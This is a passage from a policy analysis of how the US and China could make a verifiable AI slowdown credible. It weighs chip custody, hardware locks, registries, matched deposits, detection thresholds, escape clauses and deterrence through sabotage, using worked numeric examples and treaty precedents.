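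Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the steps in a similar order. Advanced chips would first get unique IDs and a registry, then random audits and records of who holds each chip, then on-chip security features, and finally a link to international safeguards. Belfield would encourage countries to join by denying advanced chips to those without certified regulation. That would have less effect on China, which already faces export limits and is building its own chips. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, so two states with only two years would have to run some phases at the same time.

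### Small matched steps

If one state sent all 40 units into custody and its rival then refused to send any, the first state would have put two thirds of its compute at risk for nothing. If it sent 4 units at a time, it would risk only 4 before finding out that its rival would not send any.

A series of small steps has a weakness at the end. A state that holds back early loses the benefit of all the later rounds, but in the last round it has no later rounds to lose. A rival that expects it to cheat in that round may hold back one round sooner. Custody can largely solve this if a state that stops shipping without good reason forfeits what it has already sent, which would be 36 units by the tenth shipment.

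Steps can also be too small. In Kydd's model, even hostile states cooperate at low stakes, so ten trivial shipments would reveal little about whether the other government is hostile. Shipments could instead start at 1 or 2 units and grow.

Matching is harder when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader has 60 units and the follower 20.

| What the states match | Leader deposits | Follower deposits | Units left at home |
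|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts | 10 | 10 | 50 and 10 |
| Shares of compute | 40 | 13 | 20 and 7 |
| Compute left at home | 40 | 0 | 20 and 20 |

If both sides staked the same amount of compute, the leader's advantage at home would grow from 3:1 to 5:1. If the follower were China, it would probably refuse, since Salib expects it to reject permanent second place. Leaving both sides with equal compute at home would suit the follower, but it would have no chips to forfeit and would have to stake something else. If both sides staked the same share of their compute, the ratio would stay at 3:1, which may be the easiest compromise to defend in both capitals.

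Some early steps may need little bargaining. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier understanding about the role of AI in which each government favored restraint for its own reasons. They negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. The two governments could publish their chip totals in the same way, but neither would send chips abroad without something in return.

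The states could also match their safety research. In Gan's example, verified matching keeps cooperation workable until month 25.5 of a pause, instead of month 18.9.

### How two devices can cover for each other

Custody depends on the host, and chip enforcement depends on the locks. The table shows breakout times at signing for the state with 60 units, assuming that enforcement covers 55 of them, including those in custody.

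| Arrangement | Both work | The locks fail | The host fails to act | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of 40 units | 12 months | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Chip enforcement | 48 months | 4 months | 48 months | 4 months |
| Both devices | 48 months | 12 months | 48 months | 4 months |

With both devices in place, a breakout takes longer than the 6 months others need to stop it, even if one device fails. If the locks have a 20 percent chance of failing, the host has a 25 percent chance, and the two failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 5 percent.

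The two devices' failures are not independent if both devices rely on the same chip registry. Suppose the state keeps 20 extra units off the registry. Nobody asks it to deposit them or fit them with locks, so it has 25 unrestricted units, counting the 5 that enforcement missed. A breakout would take 9.6 months instead of 48, or 3.2 months a year later if compute needs fell threefold. The custodian, the locks and the inspectors would all still indicate full compliance. A 10 percent chance of such a gap in the registry would raise the overall chance of failure from 5 to 14.5 percent, and adding a third device that used the same registry would not reduce that risk much.

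The remedy is a second record from a different source, such as manufacturers' sales or electricity use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing by purpose and publish the totals. In one example, a slowdown reduces research on new capabilities from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. They argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant adversarial pressure. Company logs would help inspectors see how a state uses its known chips, but would not expose a government project that the companies knew nothing about.

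The states also have to decide how many devices must flag a breach before anyone imposes a penalty. Suppose three independent checks each catch 80 percent of breaches and wrongly flag a compliant state 5 percent of the time. The earlier formula, *V*/(*q* − *f*), gives the penalty needed to deter a gain of 60.

| Reports needed | Real breaches penalized | Compliant states penalized | Penalty needed | Compliant state's expected loss |
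|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 14% | 71 | 10 |
| Any two | 90% | 0.7% | 68 | 0.5 |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% | 117 | Almost 0 |

Requiring two reports works best here. But if all three checks used the same faulty registry, they could all produce the same false accusation, and the second report would add no protection.

### The price of binding too well

A commitment that nobody can escape also binds when something has gone wrong, such as when the trigger fires by mistake. Suppose evaluators measure AI's share of research every month, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. While the true share is 40 percent, each reading has about a 2 percent chance of reaching the 50 percent trigger, which makes the chance of a false trigger about 24 percent over a year. Requiring two such readings in a row cuts that chance to less than 1 percent if the errors are independent, but delays a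 genuine trigger by at least a month.

A rival might also fake the trigger. Patell and Guest suggest that forging a properly signed message may be harder than blocking one, but fooling physical sensors into a false alarm may be easier than hiding real activity from them. They see no good option on overrides, because a power to cancel the penalty could let a very powerful state escape it, while leaving that power out risks disastrous false positives.

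A graded response would make mistakes less harmful. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. A commitment could avoid such an abrupt stop by freezing the size of training runs when automation reaches 45 percent and reducing it only at 50 percent.

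Rules can also become outdated as the technology changes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations has to drop to about a ninth of that level after two years to keep blocking that capability. Belfield notes that regulators intend to raise their compute thresholds over time so that the thresholds cover only a few frontier models. A slowdown limit would have to fall instead, and an automatic formula could easily lower it too quickly or too slowly.

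A rival might also exploit the bound party. Patell and Guest warn that once the United States can make binding promises about AI, adversaries may find it easier to coerce the country into particular ones. If chips accept any jointly signed rule, a rival might make new demands at every renewal. The states could design the chips to accept only the kinds of rules they listed at signing, though this would make outdated rules harder to fix.

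Domestic law gives limited protection against a later government that wants to leave. A new Congress can repeal a statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening Congress's say over the use of force, so that a president who broke a promise of restraint would also be defying Congress. They cite three war powers bills, none of which Congress enacted. In China, no independent court could hold the leadership to such a law.

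Public opinion might help somewhat. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Voters who would forgive a president for deceiving Beijing might still object to restarting an AI race they disliked.

### Review and escape clauses

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 is perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Before its 15-year term ended, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Washington and Moscow had reached a new agreement. They later extended the treaty's successor, New START, by five years shortly before it expired, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, accusing the United States of non-compliance. Regular renewal let the two countries adapt to great changes but did not keep Russia participating when relations broke down.

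A review clause does little to weaken a commitment's credibility if the old rules continue until both states agree on new ones. If the rules lapse without agreement, a state can escape its promise by refusing to negotiate. An AI agreement would need reviews far more often than every 15 years, perhaps every six months.

Escape clauses involve a harder choice. Suppose a state can leave openly by giving six months' notice and paying 30. If it breaches secretly, it has a 60 percent chance of suffering a penalty of 130, or 78 on average. Leaving openly gains the state less than cheating because the notice gives its rival time to prepare. The table compares three possible governments and sets the value of keeping the promise at zero.

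| Gain from cheating | Gain from leaving | Result of cheating | Result of leaving | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | −18 | −5 | Complies | Complies |
| 70 | 35 | −8 | 5 | Complies | Leaves |
| 90 | 45 | 12 | 15 | Cheats | Leaves |

With the clause, the second government leaves the agreement when it would otherwise have complied, but the rival gets six months' warning before the third leaves. The clause is worth having if the rival fears secret cheating much more than an open end to the agreement. Raising the fee to 40 would keep the second government in, but the third would go back to cheating. The notice period must also be long enough. North Korea needed to give only three months' notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, about half the time it took to extract its plutonium.

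### Packages that others have published

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If they are right about the incentives, inspections matter more than large deposits, because each state mainly needs to know that the other is complying. The incentives in Gan's example are less encouraging, since neither country would keep the agreement unless it was being monitored.

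*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, October 2026) explains to general readers why a unilateral slowdown would fail, and combines several verification methods in a short scenario. The scenario begins after a warning shot, a serious incident that alarms governments. Such an incident might create the political will that the two-year schedule lacks, but it could also leave no time to count chips, move them or test locks. Governments could prepare by taking the cheap early steps now.

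AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies more on human inspectors, who would work alongside staff at laboratories and data centers, question them and examine the equipment. According to the article, this would make it extremely difficult to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed. That is plausible at known sites, but nobody can yet rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips.

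China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a much smaller deferred commitment. A country whose model crosses a defined capability threshold would observe a "defensive catch-up period", and Beijing would promise to do the same if one of its models surpassed America's. According to the article, credible talks on control are probably not possible until China has comparable capabilities. If so, Beijing may reject the full schedule for now but accept a short delay that gives others time to fix their defenses.

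Patell and Guest's package differs from all of these because the United States could start it alone. It includes appointing officials with a record of restraint and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. These steps would do little to stop a breakout, but they could support the schedule because regular diplomacy would give a rival fresh evidence about each new government. Some could backfire. Stricter oversight of secret AI weapons, for example, might lead a rival to think that such weapons were close.

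### The case for deterrence instead

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), whom Patell and Guest quote, claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." In 2025, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should rely on deterrence instead, by threatening to use cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

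Deterrence is less vulnerable to the type shift problem because the threat does not depend on the other state's good faith. It is also less vulnerable to the power shift problem, because a larger prize gives a frightened rival more reason to act. Sabotage also takes effect before the breakout succeeds. If it cut the chance of success from 80 to 10 percent, the penalty needed in the earlier formula would fall from 240 to 7.

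But a nuclear power may also doubt a threat to bomb its data centers. The attacker has to know where the project is and how far it has progressed, which becomes harder as compute needs fall. A false alarm could start a war, which is far worse than the computing time lost when chips are locked by mistake.

Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of deliberately building trust, and that rivals may need only partial reassurance. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that decisive dominance through AI is possible, a 60 percent chance that the other state would get it, and a 50 percent chance that the other state would then use that dominance aggressively. The combined risk is 15 percent, below the 20 percent that the rival in the earlier game would accept. If the rival put each chance at 80 percent, the risk would be 51 percent, and the devices would have to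 remove about three fifths of it to reach 20 percent. The reassurance also may not have to last forever, because a rival may expect to catch up.

This reply is strongest when the agreement is signed. As AI's share of all research approaches half, governments will probably have fewer doubts about what it can do, so reassurance that was enough in month 1 may be too weak by month 24. States could keep sabotage as a last resort in case the other devices fail, but a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its chips from inspectors.
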